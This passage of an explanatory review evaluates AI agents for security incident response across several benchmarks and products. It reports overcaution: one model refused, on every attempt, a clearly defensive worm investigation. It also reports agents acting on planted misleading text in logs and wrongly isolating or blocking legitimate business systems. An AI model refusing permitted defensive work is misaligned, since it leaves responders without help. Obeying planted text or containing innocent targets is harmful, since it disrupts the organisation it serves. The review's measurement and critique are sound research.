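Claude Opus 4.7's averages cover only nine servers because, on every attempt, it refused to work on the tenth, NPM-Worm, on safety grounds and produced no report.

The attack on NPM-Worm begins with a malicious package for npm, the system JavaScript programmers use to share code. The package installs a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm searches the internal network, steals several kinds of passwords and keys, and inserts itself into other software projects. An investigator has to read the worm's code to learn what it stole and where it went, but that code may trigger a safety rule designed to stop people from writing such programs.

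The task was clearly defensive. The instructions described the agent's role as a security incident response analyst, and the agent worked from a read-only copy of the disk. Two earlier models from the same developer, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, completed the investigation, and Opus 4.6 scored 81.5 per cent for detection. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5 also refused some of the work in other investigation tests, so refusals are not confined to one model or benchmark.

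Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average for both detection and planning on the nine servers it investigated. These averages exclude the server it refused to investigate, which hides the practical effect of the refusal. If that server counted as zero, the model's detection average would fall to 71.1 per cent, which would put it eighth. Its planning average would fall to 59.2 per cent, behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about level with two other models.

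A refusal is easier to notice than a wrong answer, but it could come hours into an attack, when the team has no time to set up an alternative. A SOC should therefore test its model on realistic malware before an incident and keep a second model ready.

### Plans that nobody carried out

The judges read the remediation plans, but nobody ran them. *SecRespond* calls a plan unverified when it includes no step for checking the repair. The agents could not check repairs themselves because they had only a read-only copy of the disk.

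The instructions for the two Windows servers put more emphasis on the risk of running a plan than the Linux instructions did. They included a warning that a second agent would run every command on a working server without supervision. The planning agent had to label each step to show whether software could run it automatically, could run it only after a person approved it, or should not run it at all. If a step might lock out the server's legitimate administrators, the planning agent had to describe the risk and a manual procedure instead of writing a command. The published test did not include the second agent, so it does not show whether these labels would have prevented damage.

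A written plan can look correct and still fail. A command might name the wrong file, a scheduled job that the agent missed might restore a deleted script, or a new firewall rule might cut off customers. A stronger test would restore the server to its compromised state, carry out the plan, restart the machine, and then check whether the miner had returned and the business software still worked. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) take another approach, using a model that plans several steps ahead to compare possible actions before anyone carries them out.

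The *SecRespond* scores are probably out of date, at least for detection. The 23 models tested do not include Claude Opus 4.8, which led the Boss of the SOC test. No results for later models appear to be available, and the dataset page had no leaderboard when the benchmark came out.

Other teams can run the benchmark because the disks, instructions and scoring software are public. The checklists, which include the locations of the intruders' files, are also public. Models trained after July 2026 may therefore have seen the answers, so a fair test of them would need new servers.

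## OpenSec: containment while the attack is still moving

The agents in *SecRespond* read copies of disks, so the evidence didn't change while they worked. In a live incident, the intruder continues the attack during the investigation, and a responder has to decide when they know enough to act. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026), a simulator released in January 2026, tests that decision.

### An attacker, a defender and 15 steps

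The simulated attack follows much the same course as the payroll intrusion. The attacker sends a phishing email, uses the stolen login, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to send it out. A language model plays the attacker, but ordinary code fixes the order of the stages and limits the model's choices at each one. The attack continues unless the defender contains it.

The model under test is the defender. It has 15 steps, and can use each one to search logs, open an email or alert, isolate a machine, block an internet domain, reset an account or file its final report. Every scenario includes planted text meant to mislead the model. Evidence also carries a trust label of untrusted, corroborated or verified.

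The simulator compares the defender's actions with an answer key and ignores what its report recommends. Barnes calls each simulated incident an episode and uses four main measures:

- The containment rate is the share of episodes in which the agent takes at least one containment action.
- The false-positive rate is the share of episodes with at least one containment action against a wrong target.
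- The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containment actions that follow a search returning trusted evidence about the target.
- The time to first containment is the step at which the agent first acts.

### Right about the threat, wrong about its neighbours

Each of the four models in the paper played 40 episodes. The fourth column below is the number of episodes with a wrong action divided by the number in which the model took any action.

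| Model | Episodes with containment | Episodes with a wrong action | Wrong action, when it acted | Actions after trusted evidence | First action (average step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 70% | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 72% | 39.2% | 10.6 |

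Barnes discusses these results at more length in *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026). Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but the models also acted against harmless targets. GPT-5.2, for instance, repeatedly blocked legitimate billing and personnel websites. In the payroll case, that would be like resetting the clerk's password and then blocking the company's access to its payroll provider.

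GPT-5.2 also tended to isolate the second machine on the attacker's route, sometimes before the attacker reached it. The answer key marks this as a mistake. If the key also marks it as a mistake after the attacker arrives, some of the actions marked wrong are ones a SOC would want.

Every episode contains a real attack, so it is misleading for Barnes to describe the false positives as actions in episodes the models "should have left alone". The false-positive rate also counts an episode as a failure after a single wrong action, so it is a poor measure of how many actions were wrong. GPT-5.2 took 0.45 wrong actions for each correct one, so about 31 per cent of its containment actions were wrong.

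Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was almost the same, at 0.44. It harmed innocent targets in fewer episodes mainly because it took containment action in fewer. It took none in 15 of its 40 episodes, and the attacker reached the final stage every time. Its extra searching also didn't produce much more evidence about the targets it chose, since its evidence-gated rate was barely higher than GPT-5.2's.

Barnes ranks models by that rate, but it seems a poor guide to accuracy. Of four models tested later, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 72.2 per cent, yet took a wrong action in 92.5 per cent of episodes. GPT-5.2 Codex had a rate of only 35.2 per cent but took 0.21 wrong actions for each correct one, the best result of all eight models. Evidence can mention a machine without showing that an intruder has touched it. A search for the payroll company's backup server would return many trustworthy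 records, all about routine backups.

Barnes suspects that the models learned standard response routines in training, and that later training rewarded them for being helpful but not for holding back. All eight models began with the same three kinds of search, whatever the scenario. Barnes also suggests, but cannot confirm, that Claude Sonnet 4.5's caution reflects the safety-first principles that Anthropic, its developer, publishes. The results for Anthropic's newer models count against this, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 acted in every episode, and Opus 4.6 took a wrong action in 97.5 per cent of them.

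### How a good score can hide harm

OpenSec also gives each episode a total score, which researchers can use as a reward in training. It has four parts:

- identifying the attack: +1 for each correct detail and −0.5 for each one left unknown
- containment: +1 for each correct action and −0.5 for each wrong one
- planted text: −2 each time the agent acts on it
- speed: −0.1 for each step

An agent that isolates both the compromised PC and a healthy server still scores 1 − 0.5 = +0.5 before step costs, even though the company has lost a working server.

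Suppose that an agent thinks a target has probability p of being a correct one. Spending a step on containing it earns, on average,

p − 0.5(1 − p) − 0.1 = 1.5p − 0.6,

which is positive whenever p is above 0.4. The penalty also has a limit. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, wrong actions of one type can cost at most 1 point in total. After two wrong isolations, further ones cost only the step, so isolating another machine pays whenever it has more than a 10 per cent chance of being a correct target.

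Missed containment carries no penalty beyond the lost bonus. Suppose two agents describe the attack equally well. One contains three correct targets and two innocent ones and reports at step 8, which earns 3 − 1 − 0.8 = +1.2. The other investigates until step 13 and reports without containing anything, which earns −1.3, all from the time penalty. The second agent let the attacker take the data, but its score would have been the same if the attacker had given up.

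The total therefore favours hasty models, whereas caution improves the false-positive rate, which is zero for an agent that never acts. In the paper's 3 February 2026 version, GPT-5.2 had the highest average total, 3.46, and a false-positive rate of 97 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest total, 2.76, and the lowest false-positive rate, 72 per cent.

Barnes deliberately left out a penalty for missed containment, to first measure whether agents choose the right targets, before asking them to be thorough. Barnes also warns that the total score alone is not enough to justify deploying a model.

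### Acting on planted text

Crude planted instructions rarely worked, affecting between 0 and 7.5 per cent of episodes depending on the model. Text that blended in with ordinary security records worked more often, affecting 25 per cent of episodes for GPT-5.2, 20 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 15 per cent for both Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek v3.2. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were more vulnerable to it, at 42.5 and 45 per cent. More elaborate attempts affected at most 15 per cent of any model's episodes.

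Attackers may be able to trick an agent with containment tools into shutting down the company's own services. But the test may overstate how often this would happen. It counts a violation when the agent calls a tool using a name or other text that appeared only in planted material. Searching the logs for a planted domain name to check whether it is real therefore counts as a violation, though a careful analyst might do the same.

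### Unexplained differences between versions

The February version of the paper gives very different results for the same four models.

| Model | Acted, 3 February | Acted, current | Wrong action, 3 February | Wrong action, current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek | 100% | 92.5% | 90% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 100% | 75.0% | 97% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 62.5% | 72% | 45.0% |

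GPT-5.2's first action also moved from step 7 to step 4. Barnes does not appear to explain the changes. Some are too large to be chance, so the scenarios, settings or scoring probably differed between versions. In both versions GPT-5.2 acted earliest and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most cautious, so that contrast is more reliable than any single percentage.

The number of scenarios is also unclear. The February version describes 40 for evaluation, all of standard difficulty. The current set has 60, of which only 20 are standard, yet Barnes still reports 40 standard episodes per model. If each of those 20 ran twice, the results contain less independent evidence than 40 separate scenarios would provide. Even with 40 separate scenarios, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-positive rate would be about 31 to 60 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 68 to 91 per cent for GPT-5.2.

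One person built OpenSec, and its incidents are simulated logs with no real machines behind them. No human analysts attempted the scenarios, so it is unknown how many innocent targets an experienced responder would hit in 15 steps. The models' settings also differed. According to the leaderboard's notes, Kimi K2.5, another of the later models, reasoned before answering by default, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did not.

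Small design choices may also affect how readily models act. Models acted less readily in early versions of the simulator, before Barnes added realistic labels showing where evidence came from. The defender's instructions list every containment tool with an example of its use, which could lead a model to try them all.

### A first attempt at training

Barnes used the reward to train Qwen3-4B, the same small open model that Canale trained for triage. The trained model acted in 75 per cent of episodes and took a wrong action in 70 per cent. It contained 47.5 per cent of the correct targets and filed a report in 25 per cent of episodes.

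These training results are the same in both versions of the paper, but the comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.5 changes. The February version concludes that the model learned to act less often than Sonnet 4.5, while the current version concludes that it acts more often. Neither comparison shows the effect of training, because that would require results for Qwen3-4B before training.

Barnes proposes starting the model's training with examples of successful responses, then rewarding it for finding trusted evidence before it acts, and later adding a penalty for missed containment. The penalty would fix an obvious gap, but the reward for evidence is riskier because a model could earn it by running a cursory search on each target and then containing it regardless of the result.

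### Counting the damage from both sides

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) penalized defenders both for the attack and for the disruption their own responses caused. The agents used reinforcement learning rather than language models, but the test included people and a working network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker had two hours, and defenders could shut a machine down or block its traffic to other parts of the network.

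Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). At every time step, a defender's cost was

the sum of C + I over compromised machines, plus the sum of A over machines shut down.

Blocking a machine's traffic cost half as much as shutting it down. The table shows average total costs when simulated staff were also using the network. One attacker took the fastest route to the payroll server, while the other explored more widely.

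| Defender | Attack cost, direct attacker | Disruption cost, direct attacker | Total, direct attacker | Total, exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule: act on every alert | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 | 2,875 |

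Against the direct attacker, doing nothing led to less total harm, counting both attack damage and disruption, than any automated defence, and people did only about as well as doing nothing. The best agent would have beaten doing nothing only if attack damage had been weighted about 3.4 times as heavily. Against the exploring attacker, people did far better than every alternative. They limited attack damage about as well as the best agent and caused much less disruption because they recognised false alerts.

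Only five people took part, three against one attacker and two against the other, and the result depends on how the ratings value availability. Still, it supports Barnes's concern about disruption. It also shows why measuring wrong actions alone is not enough, since inaction looked sensible against the direct attacker but was harmful against the exploring one.

### Language models against live attacks

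In *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026), language models defended a small test network against a live attack modelled on the DarkSide ransomware group. Each model could search the records but could not change the network directly. To act, it had to submit a report in a fixed format. Ordinary code then checked that the report was complete and that the requested action was on an approved list. The only action tested was blocking a network connection.

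The models contained the attack in 13 of 18 trials, making the first block 26 to 76 seconds after receiving their instructions. In those trials the attack never spread beyond the first machine. In the other five it infected seven machines and took four files. Four of the five failed because the model's report was in the wrong format, and the fifth because the model decided that it had not confirmed an attack. Another 18 planned trials did not run because the model providers rejected the requests over an outdated model name or an unsupported setting.

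GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, and no model blocked anything other than the attacker's connection. In one trial, the same outside machine handled both the attacker's traffic and harmless monitoring data, and GPT-5.2 blocked only the attacker's port. This result looks much better than its OpenSec results, but it had only one kind of action and a list of expected services. Barbieri and colleagues did not test harmless traffic, so they cannot estimate how often the agents would block something needlessly.

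*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model defenders against a language-model attacker. The defenders could also harden machines before the attacker reached them. On a simulated military network, the attacker took over all 16 machines when nobody defended them and none when Claude Opus 4.6 did. On a company network, the same defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45 per cent.

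A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster on the company network and removed malware. The attacker still compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender, because the model had failed to replace stolen passwords and had locked itself out. The scores measure how far the attacker got but don't include how much the defence disrupted legitimate users.

### Which actions need approval

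OpenSec's defender cannot ask a person for permission or undo an action. Proposed and commercial systems usually allow at least one of these. *PocketAgents* shows that ordinary code can restrict what a model may request, but somebody still has to decide which requests to allow.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that some attacks move too fast for anyone to approve each response. It proposes that an accountable person authorise in advance a set of actions that the organisation can reverse within a tolerable time. Any other action needs approval at the time. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) applies a similar rule: its agent may end a login session by itself but needs permission to wipe data. The agent must also write a script for undoing each action it proposes, and it tests each action on a simulated copy of the network to avoid mistakes such as isolating the only DNS server.

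Microsoft already sells automatic containment in its Defender security software. Defender can isolate a device or disable an account without prior approval, using several kinds of machine learning, including small language models. New detectors first run in a mode that records what they would have done. Microsoft says it maintains at least 99 per cent confidence for containment, a measure of how often its detectors are right. At 99 per cent, 1,000 actions could still include ten mistakes, and the figure does not measure how many attacks the detectors miss.

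Isolation in Defender is temporary, and staff can lift it early. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes how staff release a device or re-enable an account after dealing with the risk. Administrators can also exempt particular accounts and devices, but Microsoft advises against this because it weakens protection.

Blackpoint Cyber (2026), which runs a security operations center for other companies, announced an agent in July that contains attacks on Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace accounts in as little as 21 seconds. IT Brief reports that the company tested the agent alongside analysts before letting it act alone, and that it passes less certain cases to a person. The announcement gives no rate of wrongful containment, so buyers cannot weigh the agent's speed against its errors.

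A reversible action can still do harm. *SecODD* (2026) works through an example in which an agent sees thousands of files being renamed on an important server, mistakes this for ransomware and isolates the machine. The renaming is part of an approved data migration, and customers lose the service until someone reconnects the server. The paper recommends giving the agent less authority when it has no information about planned changes, and suspending its authority after repeated mistakes on the same kind of critical system.

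*SecODD* would also require two independent signs of ransomware before isolation. This would protect against planted text only if the signs were truly independent, since an attacker who can write one false log entry can usually write another.

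## Planning recovery with a small model that checks its plans ahead

In the containment tests, the harm from a bad action became clear only after the agent had taken it. A planner can instead predict the outcome of each option before choosing one. Hammar and colleagues released such a planner in August 2025. It uses DeepSeek-R1-14B, a small open model with 14 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion in the full DeepSeek-R1. An organisation can run a model of that size on its own machines without sending its incident logs to an outside company. The planner reads logs, alerts and a short description of the network, then writes a recovery plan for a person to check and carry out.

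### Training examples and threat reports

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. To produce examples, Hammar and colleagues ran automated attacks, including port scans, password guessing and exploits of known flaws, on a virtual network of 64 machines. They turned the logs into 500 pairs of instructions and correct answers. In some pairs the answer is the next response action, and in others it is how far the recovery has progressed.

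Five hundred pairs were too few, so the team used Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 to generate similar ones, for a total of 68,000. More than 99 per cent of the training examples therefore came from two of the models that the planner was later compared with.

Before the model plans, ordinary code picks out addresses, machine names and vulnerability numbers from the logs. It looks them up in Open Threat Exchange, a public collection of threat reports, and adds the results to the prompt. A model whose training data ends in 2020 might suggest only isolating a machine affected by the Log4j flaw, which was discovered in 2021. With the retrieved text, it can suggest specific fixes.

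### Six stages of recovery

The planner tracks progress with a recovery state, a list of six values that are each 0 (unfinished) or 1 (finished). The last column applies the six values to the payroll case.

| Stage | Finished when | Payroll case |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | The attack cannot spread | PC isolated, administrator's account disabled |
| Assessment | Responders know its scope and severity | File server identified |
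| Preservation | Evidence is safe | Both disks copied |
| Eviction | The attacker has no access or programs left | Scheduled task removed, passwords changed |
| Hardening | The same attack would fail | Password removed from the old script |
| Restoration | Services and users are back | Payroll run resumes |

Recovery starts at (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and ends at (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The recovery time, T, is the number of actions in between. One action can finish two stages, as when a traffic filter both contains a flooding attack and shuts the attacker out.

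The list should make a planner less likely to stop after the first fix, as agents often did in *SecRespond*. But each value in the list covers the whole incident, so a model that overlooked the file server could mark eviction as finished after cleaning only the PC.

The planner chooses each action as follows:

1. The model proposes N candidate actions. The tests used three.
2. For each candidate, the model predicts the next recovery state, proposes a further action, predicts the state after that, and continues until all six values are 1. It does this M times per candidate, again three in the tests.
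3. Ordinary code averages the number of actions in each candidate's simulated recoveries and picks the candidate with the lowest average.
4. The model predicts the state after the chosen action, and the process repeats.

Suppose the candidates in the payroll case are resetting the clerk's password, isolating the PC while disabling the administrator's account, and updating the mail server. If the simulations average eight, six and nine actions, the planner picks the second candidate, which has the lowest average. Because step 4 uses a prediction, the planner can finish the plan before anyone carries out the first action.

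### A narrow definition of hallucination

Let J(s) be the expected number of actions still needed from state s if the model keeps choosing them. Hammar and colleagues call an action hallucinated if

J(current state) − expected J(next state) = 0.

An action is a hallucination in this sense if it makes no progress toward recovery. Updating a mail server that had no part in the attack would be an example. If a plan isolates the right PC but gives an invented reason, that action would not count, although the reason is a hallucination in the everyday sense.

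The definition also leaves out harmful actions. For example, wiping the PC before copying its disk could lengthen the recovery, which would make the difference negative instead of zero. The proof does not cover such actions because it assumes that every action outside the definition saves time.

### The bound and what more candidates buy

A planner that compares candidates can fail because every candidate is useless, or because it picks a useless candidate over a useful one. The proof treats these failures separately.

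Let h be the unknown probability that a single proposed action is hallucinated. An expert checks L sample actions and finds that a share h̄ of them are. For any margin ε above zero,

P(h ≥ h̄ + ε) ≤ e^(−2ε²L).

This assumes that the samples are independent and share the same h. If the N candidates are also independent, the chance that all are hallucinated is h^N, which is below (h̄ + ε)^N at the chosen confidence level.

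For example, suppose an expert checks 30 actions and finds six hallucinated, so h̄ = 0.2. For 99 per cent confidence, e^(−60ε²) must equal 0.01, which gives ε ≈ 0.277 and an upper limit on h of 0.477.

| Candidates (N) | Limit on the chance that all are hallucinated | Simulated recoveries per action | Chance of at least one in a six-action plan, at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7% | none needed | 98% |
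| 2 | 22.8% | 6 | 79% |
| 3 | 10.9% | 9 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 15 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 30 | 0.4% |

Planning time grows in proportion to the number of candidates, N, if the computer evaluates them one after another. With enough graphics processors working in parallel, the time per action stays nearly constant as N grows.

The table assumes that the planner always recognises a useful candidate. The proof guarantees this when at least one candidate is useful and

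δ > 2η × Jmax × (Ĵmax + 1).

δ is the smallest reduction in the expected number of actions that any useful action produces. Jmax is the largest value of J over all states, and Ĵmax is the largest value the model predicts. Both must be finite. For every state and action, η bounds the sum of the absolute differences between the model's predicted probabilities for the next state and the true ones. It ranges from 0, for perfect predictions, to 2. The proof also assumes enough simulations for their average to match the expected value under the model.

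This condition is hard to meet. If recovery takes six actions and each useful action shortens the remaining recovery by exactly one, then δ = 1, Jmax = Ĵmax = 6, and η must be below 1/84, or about 0.012. Each wrong prediction adds to η twice, once for the state predicted and once for the state missed, so the model could mispredict only about one outcome in 170. A planner that fails this condition may still choose well, but the proof does not guarantee it.

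Hammar and colleagues found that the share of hallucinated actions fell roughly linearly as N increased, while the bound falls exponentially. They conclude that their planner does not fully meet the conditions, partly because three simulations per candidate are too few.

### Mistakes that look-ahead can repeat

More simulations would not correct a mistaken prediction. If the model wrongly predicts that resetting the clerk's password will contain the payroll attack, every simulation will repeat that error. IRCopilot's Reflector has the same weakness because it also relies on the model that produced the work. Picking the lowest estimate may even make matters worse, because it favours actions whose difficulty the model has underestimated.

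A wrong diagnosis has a similar effect. If the logs omit the file server, the planner may find an efficient recovery for an incident on one machine when the file server was also affected. The model's predictions would then be far from the truth and the guarantee would not apply, but the planner's users would not know.

The bound also depends on h being the same for every incident. Suppose a model hallucinates 10 per cent of actions on half of all incidents and 70 per cent on the other half. The average is 40 per cent, and using that average, three candidates would all be hallucinated 0.4³, or 6.4 per cent, of the time. The true figure is (0.1³ + 0.7³) ÷ 2, or 17.2 per cent, and nearly all of those failures occur on the harder incidents.

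### Recovery "time" without a clock

The main result is recovery up to 22 per cent faster than with the frontier models of the time. The team calculated recovery time by comparing each plan with a correct one and counting 1 for each action, or 2 if the action included unnecessary steps, so unplugging a network cable counts the same as rebuilding a server from a backup. No one carried out the plans or timed them.

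The test used 25 attacks from four public datasets, along with five false alarms. The CTU dataset covers malware on Windows XP, CIC covers web and flooding attacks, AIT covers multi-stage intrusions, and CSLE covers exploits of Linux software. The planner ran on four Quadro RTX 8000 graphics cards. The table gives the average number of actions, including penalties.

| Model | CTU | CIC | AIT | CSLE | Average | Failed recoveries |
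|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model with planning | 14.22 | 12.78 | 14.41 | 12.41 | 13.46 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.51 | 13.08 | 15.53 | 16.71 | 16.21 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.39 | 13.34 | 19.19 | 21.42 | 17.09 | 4.5% |
| o3 | 18.42 | 12.71 | 19.09 | 18.90 | 17.28 | 4.2% |

The 22 per cent figure is the planner's lead over o3, the weakest of the three models it was compared with. The planner was 17 per cent better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. o3 did slightly better than the planner on the CIC dataset, contrary to the paper's claim that the planner had the shortest average on every dataset.

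The planner's clearest lead over its nearest rival was on CSLE, a dataset that Hammar helped create. The attacks in CSLE include SambaCry, Shellshock and a third exploit that the team also ran to produce training examples. Without CSLE, the planner would average 13.80 actions, 12 per cent fewer than the 15.64 of its nearest rival, DeepSeek-R1.

The paper also reports that 8.4 per cent of the planner's actions were ineffective, but this figure is probably the number of ineffective actions per plan. For every model on every dataset, subtracting the reported figure from the recovery time leaves about 5, and correct plans typically have about five actions. The planner therefore seems to have added around eight wasted steps to each plan.

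Removing one part at a time shows what mattered most:

| Version | Average actions | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 13.46 | 3.0% |
| Without retrieval | 14.68 | 4.1% |
| Without look-ahead | 20.87 | 7.8% |
| Without fine-tuning | 25.68 | 12.6% |

Look-ahead helped little in a model that had not been fine-tuned, as the theory suggests, because such a model predicts consequences badly. Without look-ahead, the fine-tuned model did worse than all three frontier models. No reported test gave Gemini or o3 the same look-ahead, so the results do not show that a small specialised model plans better than a large general one. Retrieval helped little, possibly because the attacks were old enough for the model to know about them already.

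In two simulated incidents, the planner performed about as well as PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. PPO needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each new incident, while the planner needed none.

### Asking for help when predictions disagree

The same team tried to make the planner recognise its own uncertainty. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, broaden the definition of hallucination to include harmful actions, such as shutting down an unrelated server. Their new planner compares the predicted recovery times of its candidates and calculates

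consistency = e^(−0.9V),

where V is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. If consistency is 0.9 or lower, the planner asks for feedback and proposes new candidates. Predictions of 10, 11 and 12 actions give a consistency of only 0.55. To pass, the predictions must typically lie within about a third of an action of their mean.

The team set this threshold using 100 cases in which the planner's choice was hallucinated. The proof guarantees that at most 5 per cent of similar cases will pass, even if the predictions are inaccurate. The guarantee holds only if future incidents resemble the 100 cases, which a new kind of attack might not. Candidates that share a mistake would also agree with one another and pass.

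When the planner could not abstain, the share of hallucinated actions rose from 2 to 6 per cent. Its recoveries averaged 12.02 actions, 30 per cent fewer than o3's. But the planner received feedback explaining why an action would or would not work, and the frontier models did not. About half of its requests for feedback were unnecessary.

### An agent that revises its diagnosis

Gao, Hammar and Li (2026), in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, address the risk of a wrong diagnosis. Their agent, published in the AAAI Symposium Series, uses the same 14-billion-parameter model and much of the same training data. It works in a loop:

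1. It reads the logs and estimates the six-part recovery state.
2. It forms a hypothesis about the attacker's tactics, using the ATT&CK catalogue.
3. It proposes three actions and simulates three recoveries for each, predicting the alerts that should follow as well as the next state.
4. It takes the best action and compares the real alerts with the predicted ones.
5. If they differ significantly, GPT-5.2 suggests a different tactic, and the agent plans again.

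In the payroll case, the agent might first assume that the intruder has only the clerk's password, and predict that resetting it will stop the suspicious logins. An alert from the file server would contradict that prediction, and GPT-5.2 might then suggest that the intruder has moved to other machines.

The comparison depends on how accurately the model predicts alerts. Its F1 score was between 0.74 and 0.88 for four common combinations of attack tactics, but 0.57 for normal activity. A mismatch may therefore come from a bad forecast rather than a wrong diagnosis. The model predicted the full recovery state correctly in 98 per cent of test examples, though these came from the same largely synthetic dataset as its training examples. Under its instructions, a finished stage cannot become unfinished, so its simulations cannot include an intruder who gets back in.

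Gao and colleagues report an average recovery time of 10.3, which they describe as up to 23 per cent faster than frontier models. The 23 per cent is actually the gap to the earlier planner's 13.46, and the gap to Gemini 2.5 Pro is 36 per cent.

Neither gap is reliable. The scores for the earlier planner and the frontier models exactly match those in the earlier paper, but the new agent was scored under a different system, in which GPT-5.2 judged its actions and a failed recovery counted as 20. GPT-5.2 also helped the agent revise its diagnoses, so it might accept a plan based on a mistake that GPT-5.2 itself had made.

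Removing the revision step worsened the score from 10.3 to 12.62, a smaller effect than removing look-ahead or fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues suggest that plans of about five actions give the agent little opportunity to revise.

### Running the plans on test networks

Two follow-ups from August 2026 used real commands instead of counting actions. Both used a digital twin, a working copy of the affected network where a planner can test a repair before anyone applies it to the real one.

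*Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (Gao, Li and Hammar, 2026) tests a recovery system on a network of five servers, attacked in three different ways. The system chooses which server to recover next by simulating how the attack could spread. The small model then proposes repairs for that server, and the system rejects any that fail on the digital twin, a virtual copy of the network. Over 50 runs of each attack, the system recovered the network about 90 per cent of the time. None of the four frontier models in the comparison, which included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, reached 75 per cent.

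Versions of IRCopilot and the 2025 planner scored only 50 to 65 per cent when their plans were run. The 2025 planner had failed in 3 per cent of incidents when its plans were marked without being run. The two results are not directly comparable, because the incidents differed and the team had adapted both systems. Still, the contrast suggests that a plan can satisfy a marker but fail when someone runs it.

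The 90 per cent figure also warrants caution because the team measured success on the same twin that the system could use to test commands and discard those that failed. A frontier model with the same chance to test and retry might have done much better.

*Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (Gao, Chen and Li, 2026) uses a larger network of 33 components and adds a check on the diagnosis. The system replays the inferred attack on the digital twin, compares the effects with those of the real incident, and revises the diagnosis once if they differ. A separate model, Qwen3.6-27B, writes the repair commands and the commands that verify them. The table shows the average of the published accuracies for individual attack steps and compares the system's recovery with that of the most successful frontier model in each scenario.

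| Attacker | Attack steps identified, before and after replay | Recovered: system | Recovered: best frontier model | Planning: system | Planning: same frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 50% and 60% | 90% | 72% (GPT-5.5) | 80 min | 29 min |
| Experienced | 76% and 87% | 88% | 67% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 103 min | 74 min |
| Expert | 100% and 100% | 86% | 60% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 107 min | 80 min |

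Replay helped most with one step of the experienced attacker's route, exploiting a flaw that gives an ordinary user administrator rights. The system identified this step in 15 per cent of attempts before the replay and 65 per cent afterwards.

Against the novice, the system still missed 40 per cent of the attack steps but had its highest recovery rate. This may be because a recovery counts as successful if all six stages reach 1 and the commands pass their checks, which do not include replaying the original attack against the repaired network. A repair could therefore pass while leaving open a route that the system never identified.

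Running the chosen commands took less than two and a half minutes in every scenario, so planning accounts for almost all the delay. The recovery model in this 33-component study also assumes that the attacker infects no new machines in the meantime. In the payroll case, a planner that started at 09:48 and took 80 minutes would finish at 11:08, three minutes after the intruder reached the file server, so its plan would already be out of date. A SOC using such a planner would need to contain the attack first with quick, reversible actions, and use the planner for eviction, hardening and restoration.

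## Copilots in working security teams

Analysts in a working SOC have to know when to believe a copilot, so good benchmark scores do not guarantee that it will help them. Evidence from practice comes mainly from Microsoft Security Copilot, a widely sold commercial product, and from assistants that researchers built inside individual SOCs.

### What Microsoft Security Copilot does

Yusifbayli (2025), in *Use of AI-based security tool assistance for improving the technical analysis*, a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology, describes how Security Copilot supports an investigation:

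1. Sensors on laptops and servers send events to Microsoft Defender and to Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM system. These tools raise alerts and group them into incidents.
2. When an analyst opens an incident, Copilot writes a summary with a timeline and a list of the accounts and machines affected.
3. The analyst asks further questions in ordinary language, and Copilot turns them into database queries.
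4. Copilot suggests responses, such as isolating a device or disabling an account, and the analyst decides whether to carry them out.

Copilot also explains scrambled scripts, which helps analysts who cannot decode them. But when an alert lacked details such as which program was involved, Copilot gave only a generic answer.

Newer parts of the product need less supervision. Microsoft announced 11 agents in 2025. *Announcing Public Preview* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes them as autonomous while "keeping your team in control". One of them, the Phishing Triage Agent, reads emails that staff have reported as suspicious and closes the reports it judges harmless, so analysts see only the rest.

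A later agent in Microsoft Defender searches for attacks that existing alerts missed. It has been running in tens of thousands of customers' networks since February 2026, according to Security Point Break's *Microsoft Reveals Production Metrics for Defender's AI Hunter* (2026). Microsoft has published 120 days of results, but they come from its own environment and data.

### Microsoft's own trials

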